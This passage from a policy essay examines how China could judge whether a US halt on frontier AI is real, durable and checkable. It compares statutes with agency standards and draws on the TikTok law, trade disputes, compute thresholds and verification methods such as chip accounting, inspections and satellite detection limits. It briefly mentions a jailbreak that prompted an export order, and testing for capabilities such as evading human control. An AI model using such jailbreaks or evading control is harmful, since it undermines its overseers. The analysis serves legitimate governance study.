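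Presidents may also send the Senate mainly the promises they already intend to keep. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that treaties serve to signal an intention to comply, because they take so much time and effort. If so, a rival learns something about the president who chose the treaty but much less about the next president.

This work is also hard to apply to a halt. Congress can block food aid by refusing to fund it, but it has no equally simple way to make a reluctant president shut a laboratory, because the investigators and prosecutors who enforce a ban answer to the president. Martin also expected legislatures to insist on a formal role when they disagree with the executive, which is when a president would be least inclined to enforce a ban.

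### The TikTok law

In 2024 wide bipartisan majorities in Congress passed a law that would cut TikTok off from US app stores and web hosting unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline for several hours (Fortune, 2026), but on his first day in office President Trump signed an order to keep it running while his administration looked for a buyer.

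The TikTok law allowed the president one extension of at most 90 days, according to Democracy Docket's *Trump Is Using TikTok To Claim Imperial Powers*, but Trump extended the pause repeatedly. In September 2025 he moved the date to December 16 and then to January 23, 2026, CBS News reported. The sale closed on January 22, a year and two days after his first order. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX jointly own 45% of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

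Apple and other companies would have broken the law by carrying the app, so the government wrote to reassure them. The Department of Justice (2025) told Apple in a letter of April 5, 2025, that the law, "properly read", did not infringe the president's core powers over national security and foreign policy. Other letters told companies that they had committed no violation and gave up the government's claims against them. The letters became public only in July, when the department released them after a freedom-of-information request (Rozenshtein, 2025). Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* objects that the same reasoning would let a president ignore "many, many hundreds of statutes". A president could easily apply it to a law that halted American AI partly to influence China, because that law would bear on foreign policy.

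The TikTok law did lead ByteDance to give up control, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that the company would keep less than 20% of the stock, as the law required. But a year's delay does not prevent a sale, whereas leaving a halt unenforced for a year allows a year of training. Anyone with a phone could also see that TikTok was still running. If a president sent similar letters to AI laboratories, a foreign government might not learn that training had continued until a stronger model appeared.

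Xi Jinping saw first-hand how an American president could treat a statute as something to bargain over. Trump said that Xi had approved the TikTok deal in a phone call. The flexibility that helped a Chinese company in that case would help American companies under an AI halt.

A halt with criminal penalties, such as the one the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act proposes, might be somewhat harder to set aside. A president can issue pardons only for crimes already committed, so an engineer who helped restart a laboratory would be relying on the president to issue one before leaving office. Lawyers would certainly advise staff not to help, and some staff would probably refuse.

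### Eighteen days in June

An administrative restriction can begin and end much faster. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, the company switched both off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in Fable 5.

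The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government does not make such letters public and had published neither this order nor its reasons. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

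Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials at the Commerce Department by June 15. In the last full week of June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, which amounted to a waiver. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal testers early access to its future models. But Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Foreign governments could see the models go offline and return, but could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or officials had relaxed their standard.

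The order stopped customers from using two models but did not stop anyone from training new ones, so it was not a halt on frontier development. Anthropic said, however, that the same standard applied to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because it suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that suspicion was right, officials set a requirement that nobody could meet and dropped it after 18 days. The episode is better evidence of how fast officials can act than of how long a formal standard would last, since a published rule covering every developer would take longer to remove and this dispute involved a company already at odds with the administration.

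### Would a standard attract less opposition?

Defenders of safety standards can reply that it matters little how easily a standard can be reversed if nobody tries to reverse it. A statute called a ban is an easy target for slogans and campaign promises. A technical standard is duller, and companies that have spent heavily to meet it may not want newcomers to escape the same expense. A later president could also keep the standard as ordinary consumer protection without endorsing a halt.

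An agency standard that costs companies little could plausibly last because few people care enough to attack it, but few would defend it either. The Energy Department repealed a rule on showerheads in 2025 and nobody sued, which Hart-Curran and Kranz tentatively attribute to almost all showerheads already complying. A standard that idled every frontier lab would probably meet much more opposition. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that when the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, the head of the chipmaker AMD told Congress her company was "happy" to see it go. Frontier labs may also be able to reach officials quickly. Anthropic, then worth nearly a trillion dollars, needed only three days to get its engineers into the Commerce Department.

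Developers would fight either kind of halt because of the losses it would cause them. To escape a statute, they would need a majority in Congress or a president willing to ignore the law. They could try to weaken an agency standard by asking for a new test, a longer deadline or a single waiver, and each request would look reasonable. The argument that a standard would provoke less opposition is strongest for one that slows development without stopping it, since developers can tolerate that for years.

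### How long should a rival expect each halt to last?

How much harder a statute is to reverse depends on whether the president will obey it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a president has a 30% chance each year of trying to end the halt. Under an agency standard, 90% of attempts succeed. Under a statute, Congress agrees to repeal the law in 20% of attempts. If the president is also willing to ignore the law, and this works in half of the cases where repeal fails, 60% of attempts succeed.

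| Form of halt | Chance that it ends in a given year | Chance that it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency standard** | 27% | 39% |
| **Statute that presidents obey** | 6% | 83% |
| **Statute that presidents may ignore** | 18% | 55% |

The statute does better than the agency standard in both versions, but it loses more than half of its advantage over three years if presidents may ignore it. A rival that wanted to be two-thirds sure of a three-year halt would accept only a statute it expected presidents to obey, and after the TikTok case, Beijing has reason to doubt that they would.

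A rival should therefore look first at who would enforce the statute. If the president who signed it had campaigned for it, non-enforcement is unlikely before the next inauguration, but a successor might not enforce it. If Congress passed it over a veto, enforcement could be weak from the first day.

The rival should also check what would end the halt. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last only until the new department was ready, so an administration that wanted to end it early could do so without repeal by getting the department ready quickly. It would have less room to do this if the halt ended on a fixed date or on a condition outside the executive's control. For example, a foreign nuclear test would have released the United States from its 1992 testing law.

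A rival state is safest assuming that a halt under an agency standard will last only as long as the officials in charge want it to, and that it may end before anyone abroad notices. Repealing a statute would give the rival more warning, because Congress has to debate and vote in public. But if the president stops enforcing the statute, the rival may get no more warning than it would under an agency standard.

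## How does a rival read a halt that comes from a safety standard?

Officials in Beijing could miss the end of a halt under a safety standard, or doubt that it ever began. A standard contains no statement that a halt is its aim, so they have to infer its purpose from the rule and its effects. But governments with very different aims could have written the same rule.

### Several motives for one rule

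A government might adopt a strict standard to restrain a dangerous technology, protect consumers or shield established companies. It might also want to keep the strongest models for its own armed forces and intelligence agencies. That would be nearly the opposite of restraint, because laboratories would keep building the models and only the public would go without them.

The details of a rule give the rival some clues.

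| Motive | What the standard would probably cover | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of losing control** | Training and in-house use as well as release | A rule that applies only at release |
| **Consumer protection** | Products sold to the public | A rule that covers models nobody intends to sell |
| **Favouring established companies** | Requirements that cost newcomers the most | An exemption for small or cheap competitors |
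| **Keeping strong models for the state** | Public release, with early access for agencies | A rule that binds military laboratories too |

One rule can serve several of these motives. The economist Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulation often lasts because moralists and profiteers both want it. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and so did the bootleggers who sold it illegally that day. The supporters of an AI standard could similarly include people who fear extinction and companies that fear competition. The rival has to guess which of them would still support the standard if the halting country began to fall behind.

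### What a fall in releases reveals

Suppose American companies release no new frontier models for six months. Chinese analysts consider three explanations and think them equally likely at first: the laboratories have stopped training, they are training but cannot release the results, or the next models are simply late. Either of the first two would guarantee a six-month gap, and we assume the third has a 20% chance of producing one.

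By Bayes' rule, the chance that training has stopped rises from 33% to 45%. The chance that the laboratories are training in private also rises to 45%, and the chance of an ordinary delay falls to 9%. A longer silence would nearly rule out a delay, but it would be just as likely under private training as under a halt, so the analysts could never be more than 50% sure of a halt. In the assurance game described earlier, the rival would stop only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other side had stopped, so on these assumptions no period without releases would be long enough to persuade it.

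The rival could learn more if the agency kept a public register of the applications it refused, especially applications to train models. In the earlier example, repeated refusals slowly persuaded the rival only because it could see them. If the agency treated applications as trade secrets, the rival would lose that evidence.

If a state halts without explaining why, its rival could even race harder. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will understandably assume it is racing recklessly. If American releases stopped without explanation, some officials in Beijing would suspect that the US government had taken the best models for itself.

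### The halt ends when somebody passes

A standard that no developer can yet meet stops development only until one meets it or the regulator relents. If a company finds a reliable way to show that a stronger model will be safe, it gets its licence and the halt ends without anyone breaking a promise. This is much of the standard's appeal to its supporters, who want safe AI and don't want to stop it for its own sake.

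China would have to consider whose developers are likely to meet the standard first. According to Sheehan, technical research on frontier safety is long established in the United States and newer in China. If both countries adopted identical tests, American laboratories might pass a year earlier, and for that year the shared standard would hold back only Chinese laboratories. Matching bans would not have this problem.

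Sharing safety research would help. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that both countries commit to publishing their latest research on alignment (giving models the right goals) and control (restraining models that lack them). It argues that better techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. That is less plausible under a standard nobody can meet yet, because the first company whose technique was good enough to pass would be the only one allowed to build stronger models.

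A rival state would struggle to tell an approval that follows a scientific advance from one that follows pressure from the White House. The agency could publish the safety case to show the difference, but a good safety case describes in detail what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Officials would be reluctant to give a rival that information, possibly for sound security reasons.

### The framework Washington will not publish

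The Trump administration's executive order of June 2, 2026, is a live test of how outsiders read an opaque standard. It called for the government to review "covered frontier models" before their release, with companies taking part voluntarily. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* says the administration presented the order as consistent with its preference for deregulation while also addressing national security.

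The White House says it finalized the framework on August 1, and its staff briefed selected companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which would leave other companies, researchers and American allies to guess what the framework says. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) still reported one detail, that the framework exempts lower-cost "open" models. Anyone can download and run these models, and many of the best are Chinese.

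The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. The group objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the government has not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies involved. The two sides reached an agreement over the documents in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

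*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes an October 30 letter in which the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One was a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited three exemptions for it, including the one for classified information. If part of the framework is classified, an American negotiator could not simply give China a copy to prove that it was strict.

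The few public facts fit several motives. The framework applies at release, so it does not stop anyone from training a stronger model, and early access would suit a government that wanted to use such models first. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, whom the White House largely left out of the preview. But the framework exempts open models, which helps those same developers and leaves a big gap if officials designed it to protect the largest laboratories.

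Whether the framework binds anyone is also disputed. The White House calls it voluntary, while Protect Democracy says the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. After the government forced two Anthropic models offline in June, other developers may well have doubted that they could safely refuse to take part. Still, a foreign government would find it hard to trust a restriction that the White House itself calls voluntary.

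### Two readings of the same evidence

China's most detailed public response came on August 30, 2026, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account frequently signals official policy thinking. Its post, *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic has caught the American disease"), mostly attacks the company but ends with two conditions for talks with Washington.

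The first condition is that the two sides jointly distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. Yuyuan Tantian suggests that they could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause serious harm, but says that ordinary research and commercial use should not face "secret interference". The account accuses Washington of calling Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open.

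The second condition is that the United States show that its rules bind its own companies before it asks China to restrict releases and disclose risks. The post argues that Washington should investigate American developers, publish the purpose, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and have third parties audit them. The phrase probably refers to the ways Anthropic's coding tool detects who and where its users are, which the post discusses at length. The account wanted public proof that American rules apply to American companies. The White House framework, which it did not ask for by name, cannot provide that proof because it is confidential and voluntary.

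Yuyuan Tantian also read the June executive order as a retreat. According to the post, an early version would have given the government 90 days of access to a model before its release, while the final version gave it 30 days and repeatedly described participation as voluntary. The account concluded that the government had relaxed its standards to preserve American technological hegemony.

The Center for American Progress drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. It argues that administration officials with a clear bias against regulation quickly reversed course by adopting a "secret, de facto licensing system", which "demonstrates U.S. willingness to act". It also considers the second Chinese condition mostly met. American models already face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese open models do, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois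 law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The companies went a little further in December, when the White House announced that they would hire an external auditor and set minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

The think tank has a point about the about-face, since a government reveals more when it acts against its known preferences than when it follows them. The about-face shows that the administration takes some dangers seriously, perhaps cyberattacks above all, but it gives much less evidence about whether the administration would slow its own laboratories to avoid them. Most of the evidence on the second condition is also public. A Chinese official can read the Illinois statute and count the lawsuits, but can only guess at the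 framework.

Chinese researchers have other reasons for doubt. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre, observes that Washington wants to discuss shared frontier risks while expanding sanctions and export controls against China. Open statements also attract suspicion. When Anthropic called in June for the major laboratories to slow down or pause, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University's CGAIG, pointed out that the company had reportedly just filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Chinese analysts would surely also ask who had lobbied for a statute, but they could at least read its text.

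### Europe's unwritten moratorium

Governments have faced this problem before in trade. From late 1998 until May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. European law provided for a safety review of each product, and no law suspended those reviews. But in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing such products. Together they had enough votes to block the qualified majority needed for approval. The European Commission could have pushed applications through anyway but did not.

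The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU replied that there was no moratorium. It argued that applications were moving through the system and that individual delays had their own explanations, such as requests for more data.

The complainants therefore had to prove that the moratorium existed before they could argue that it was illegal. With no legal text to cite, they relied on the absence of final approvals, the histories of individual applications, the 1999 declaration, and documents and speeches in which European officials themselves talked about a moratorium. The WTO panel accepted their case in September 2006, in a report of more than a thousand pages, *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It found that a general de facto moratorium had been in force from June 1999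 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, and that it had caused undue delay. The panel also upheld 24 of 27 complaints about delays to particular products, but it did not decide whether the crops were safe.

Outsiders can prove a de facto halt even when the government responsible denies it. But it took these three more than three years, and by then approvals had resumed. They also had unusually good evidence. The five countries had publicly stated their aim, which the approval record alone could not have shown, and some of the applicants were American companies that knew where their files had stalled. China would probably lack this second kind of evidence, because its developers would have no applications waiting at an American AI agency.

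### Turning farm barriers into numbers

In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, negotiators tried to abolish opaque barriers. Governments had protected their farmers with quotas, minimum import prices and variable levies, which rose whenever world prices fell so that imports never became cheaper. Some used discretionary licences, which let officials decide which imports to allow. A country that offered to loosen such a system could not easily show how much it was giving up, and its partners could not tell how much to offer in return.

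The solution was tariffication, the conversion of each barrier into a tariff that gave about the same protection. Negotiators measured that protection by the gap between domestic and world prices in 1986–88. If wheat sold for $300 a tonne at home and $200 abroad, the equivalent tariff was $100, or 50%. Developed countries then had to cut their farm tariffs by an average of 36% over six years, and each tariff by at least 15%. An average cut would take the wheat tariff from 50% to 32%. Developing countries had to make smaller cuts, over ten years.

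Governments did the conversions themselves, and many exaggerated. Merlinda Ingco, an economist at the World Bank, found in *Tariffication in the Uruguay Round* (1996) that countries had often set their new tariff ceilings well above the protection they had been giving. If the country in the example claimed a 90% tariff, it could make the full cut and still charge 58%, more than before. Governments also left some barriers unconverted. Japan, for example, did not replace its restrictions on rice imports with a tariff until 1999. Even so, later negotiators could compare and bargain over figures they had not had before.

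The United States could do something similar with a safety standard that nobody could meet. It could announce the standard's practical effect, for example that no American company may train a model with more than a stated number of operations, and China could then offer the same limit. The United States would also be tempted to exaggerate, by choosing a number above anything its laboratories had planned. Neither country could check the number with anything like the price gap. Nobody can calculate how many operations correspond to "adequate evidence of safety", and each year better methods let developers build stronger models with the same number of operations.

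Democracies have political reasons to keep their trade barriers opaque. Daniel Kono's *Optimal Obfuscation* (2006) compared trade policy in 75 countries in the 1990s. More democratic countries had lower tariffs, but they relied more on quotas and similar barriers, and even more on product standards. Kono argues that voters readily understand a tariff as a tax on what they buy, but find the effect of a technical standard hard to judge. Politicians who compete for votes therefore cut tariffs and protect their industries with less visible barriers.

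This suggests that a democratic government might choose a safety standard for AI to hide its purpose. It could be trying to halt without alerting voters who want to win the race, or to keep racing while voters who want a halt believe they have one. Kono's governments resemble the second kind, since they looked more committed to free trade than they were. The comparison is weaker on who would be fooled, because a halt would cost developers and their investors most, and they employ lawyers to read regulations. An opaque standard might confuse voters and Chinese analysts but not the companies most opposed to it.

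The trade cases differ from AI in two ways that matter more. The complainants in the crop dispute wanted the halt to end, and the EU had no reason to pretend it was blocking crops. With AI, a state racing ahead would want its rival to believe it had stopped, and could stage much of the kind of evidence that persuaded the WTO panel, such as stalled applications and officials who spoke of stopping. A mistake about AI could also do more lasting harm. Misjudging a partner's farm policy loses a country some exports until it finds out, and the WTO can rule on the dispute. If it wrongly believes that a rival has halted AI work, it might fall behind for good, and no court could hear its complaint.

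### A rule that China can already match

The best argument for standards is that China already has institutions for setting and applying them. Over the past four years, according to Sheehan, China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. Companies must register their models and have them tested against technical standards written by experts from industry, academia and government. If the United States published a safety standard, American officials would have obvious counterparts in Beijing, with their own tests to compare. China has no such counterpart for a ban on frontier development and would have to create one.

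Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable exchanges would be about testing for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Under Yuyuan Tantian's first condition, the two sides would define such capabilities together and might then restrict them together. A ban is hard to adopt in stages, but the officials could agree on a test for one capability, see how each government applied it, and then move on to another.

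Standards also let both governments restrict their developers without appearing to give in to the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to the Center for American Progress, that the United States could not pause because China would not, yet the same administration was already reviewing models before their release. President Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, so he could present a tougher Chinese standard as his own policy without mentioning Washington. Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. He warns against letting China trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not make anyone safer.

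China and the United States have both imposed a similar halt on an aircraft. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the model, and the American regulator followed two days later. Neither government had to negotiate or concede anything. The American regulator cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020, but the Chinese regulator didn't approve its return until December 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't put it back into passenger service until January 2023. Observers disagreed about how much of the delay was caution and how much was retaliation in a trade dispute. A safety decision can therefore leave doubt about its motive even when the halt itself is easy to observe.

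But China's present system would not match a halt. Its early rules mainly controlled the content AI systems showed the public, and Sheehan says regulation did not dramatically slow Chinese innovation. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public, so a laboratory can train a stronger model for its own use without registering it. If the United States adopted a strict standard for releases and China matched it, both countries could keep training models in private. To match a halt, China would have to extend its rules to training and make the tests much harder to pass.

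The United States would have to change its approach at least as much. It would need to publish the standard, apply it before training begins, report refusals, and explain what evidence would lead to an approval. China could then see most of what it would see under a statute, except a declaration that stopping was the aim. But American opponents of a halt could see the same things, and the president would lose much of the political cover that made the standard attractive.

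## Which kind of halt can be checked from abroad?

China could learn from a public record of refused applications what an American agency had decided, but not whether the laboratories were obeying. To check that, a foreign government needs a definition of the forbidden act, an observable sign of it, and a baseline for comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union had all three in 1974, when they agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, because seismologists could compare the tremor from an explosion with those from earlier tests. AI training produces no such tremor, so verification depends much more on how lawmakers word the prohibition.

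### Counting operations and judging safety

A compute threshold limits something countable, the number of operations in a training run. This is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they spend on the run. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10^25 operations, or about 2.8 million hours of work for chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If a data center's records account for all but one million of its chip-hours since the halt began, nobody can have completed a forbidden run there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. An inspector still has to check the records, but the inspector and the operator agree on what they are counting.

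A requirement to show that a model is safe gives a foreign inspector nothing to count. Two honest experts can read the same safety case and disagree, and a Chinese expert would probably not be allowed to read it. Scher and Thiergart think that ideal international coordination might rest on approved safety cases, but they used compute thresholds because AI safety was too poorly understood. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also use compute thresholds in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit computing operations as a proxy.

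A statute can be as hard to check as a safety standard. The core ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, depends partly on whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. A data center that held such a system would look like any other, and nobody could safely test whether the system had that ability. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence in nearly the same way. But it also counts any unauthorised AI development beyond its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a system is superintelligent.

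A safety standard can also set a numerical threshold, and a published threshold matters more for checking than whether lawmakers call their rule a ban. Suppose an agency requires a licence for every training run above 10^25 operations and publishes each licence it grants. Until it grants one, China has to check that nobody is training above the threshold, just as it would under a ban. After the first licence, a large training run could be lawful or a violation, so China would have to assess the agency's judgement as well as the laboratory's conduct.

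Any fixed limit on operations becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. At that rate, a developer that stayed just under 10^25 operations could, after two years, build a model that would have needed nine times as many at the start. A single advance can also bring a sudden gain, as when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

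Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 models that OpenAI had trained since 2022. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use this measure to set common limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think companies could game a limit on loss, though less easily than a safety case, because loss is a concrete number. A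 limit on loss is also harder for a foreign state to check, because measuring loss requires access to the model itself, while a rough count of operations requires only facts about chips and time.

### A draft treaty built on numbers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, so their limits are strict. They measure chips in H100 equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia data-center chip.

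| What the draft limits | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a new model** | 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| **Further training of an older model** | 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| **Training without oversight** | 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| **Chips outside declared sites** | 16 H100 equivalents in one cluster | The owner must move them to a monitored site |

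Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model unobserved but could hardly reach the limit. That limit is a tenth of the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is also below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, so it leaves some margin for better algorithms.

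Article V would give each country 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared sites and register their locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Article VI covers chip factories, and Article VII covers how the chips are used. Under Article IV, inspectors from both countries would see the code and data for each medium-sized training run and approve the run in writing at the site, though either country could refuse approval.

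Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. A state that halted alone could still invite inspectors or publish a register of its chips. If it did neither, its rivals would have to rely mostly on their own intelligence services.

### How ready are the methods?

Some of the most useful methods are old and simple, while many of the precise ones still need years of work. The table combines assessments from Scher and Thiergart, the draft treaty, and Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

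| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images, heat and power use** | Where large data centers are and whether they are running | Probably ready for sites above about 10,000 H100 equivalents |
| **Chip accounting** | How many chips exist and where they went | Possible now, with access to factories, sales records and sites |
| **Inspectors and cameras on site** | Whether declared chips are still there or switched off | Ready, with access |
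| **Rerunning a sample of the work** | Whether operators described their work truthfully | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| **Tamper-resistant devices on chips** | Where chips are and what kind of work they do | Two to five years for robust versions |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Secret projects, and research that needs few chips | Ready |

A data center with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power draw. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find one with 1,000, and expect that one with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. But even when a data center has been found, it is hard to tell from outside whether it is training a model. During a halt, a company would probably use its training chips to serve customers, and the building would look as hot and busy as before. Satellites are much better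 suited to checking a moratorium on new data centers, like the one Sanders proposed in March, because construction is visible from space. However, such a moratorium would still allow training in existing data centers.

More precise tools could distinguish training a model from serving customers. Metering a data center's power draw could reveal the type of work it is doing. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then wipe its memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, reviewed these and other technologies in August 2026 and found none of them mature. It reported that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification.

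Chip accounting works because so few companies make the important parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. Both are in countries friendly to Washington, so the United States could probably trace most foreign-made chips in China more easily than China could trace chips in America. The growing number of chips made in China would be harder to trace. Scher and Thiergart still recommend tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

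Inspectors with access to a site can do a lot without new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on equipment and material at nuclear facilities. In a data center, inspectors could count chips and limit the speed of the cables between groups of them. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so slow cables would make training impractical but still allow the chips to answer questions. This limit could probably work with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

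None of this stops researchers from finding better methods. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop. Clusters that small are effectively undetectable. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. A safety standard that applies only to models would not cover this research. A statute could forbid some of it, although legislators would struggle to define which research to ban.

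People may notice violations that satellites miss. Scher lists 28 possible methods for verifying limits on research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against covert projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview those most likely to know something. Governments could pay informants and offer their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

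A clear ban makes it easier for whistleblowers to know what to report. Under a ban, an engineer who sees a run of 10^26 operations knows that it is illegal, whereas under a confidential standard the engineer might assume that the agency had approved it. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research, and a laboratory with fewer human staff would have fewer potential witnesses.

Secret data centers remain the hardest problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

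### Caps on research compute or capability thresholds?

Americans who want to slow AI development also disagree about what to count. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a rule much like the safety standards discussed here, under which a developer must stop if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants an international slowdown. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore make unprincipled judgements under great pressure to approve, and might favour some companies over others. He adds that the rule would do nothing about the theft of algorithms, and might slow development too late or for too long.

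Westover would rather restrict AI research directly, for example by capping the computing power that companies spend on it at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a cap could work. A company would log every job on its chips, separate the jobs that make AI more capable from the rest, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In one example, work on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and the company uses most of the difference to serve customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that nearly every form of pacing needs such verified disclosures, because a developer could otherwise follow the rule on some of its chips and hide the others.

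Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a threshold targets the danger itself, whereas a cap also holds back harmless research. Amodei would add a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. A rival would struggle to verify this wait because it could not easily find out when the model was finished or what engineers were using it for.

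A government that only wants to check the rule from abroad can ignore much of this dispute, which is mostly about how to make AI safer. Stolen algorithms and excessive delay matter a great deal to the United States, but they do not affect China's ability to tell whether American companies are obeying. Unprincipled judgement and favouritism do affect it, because they make it even harder for Chinese observers to know why an auditor approved a model. Westover also doubts promises to stop once the danger becomes clear. This matters abroad because foreign governments have nothing to inspect today if a promise only concerns the future.

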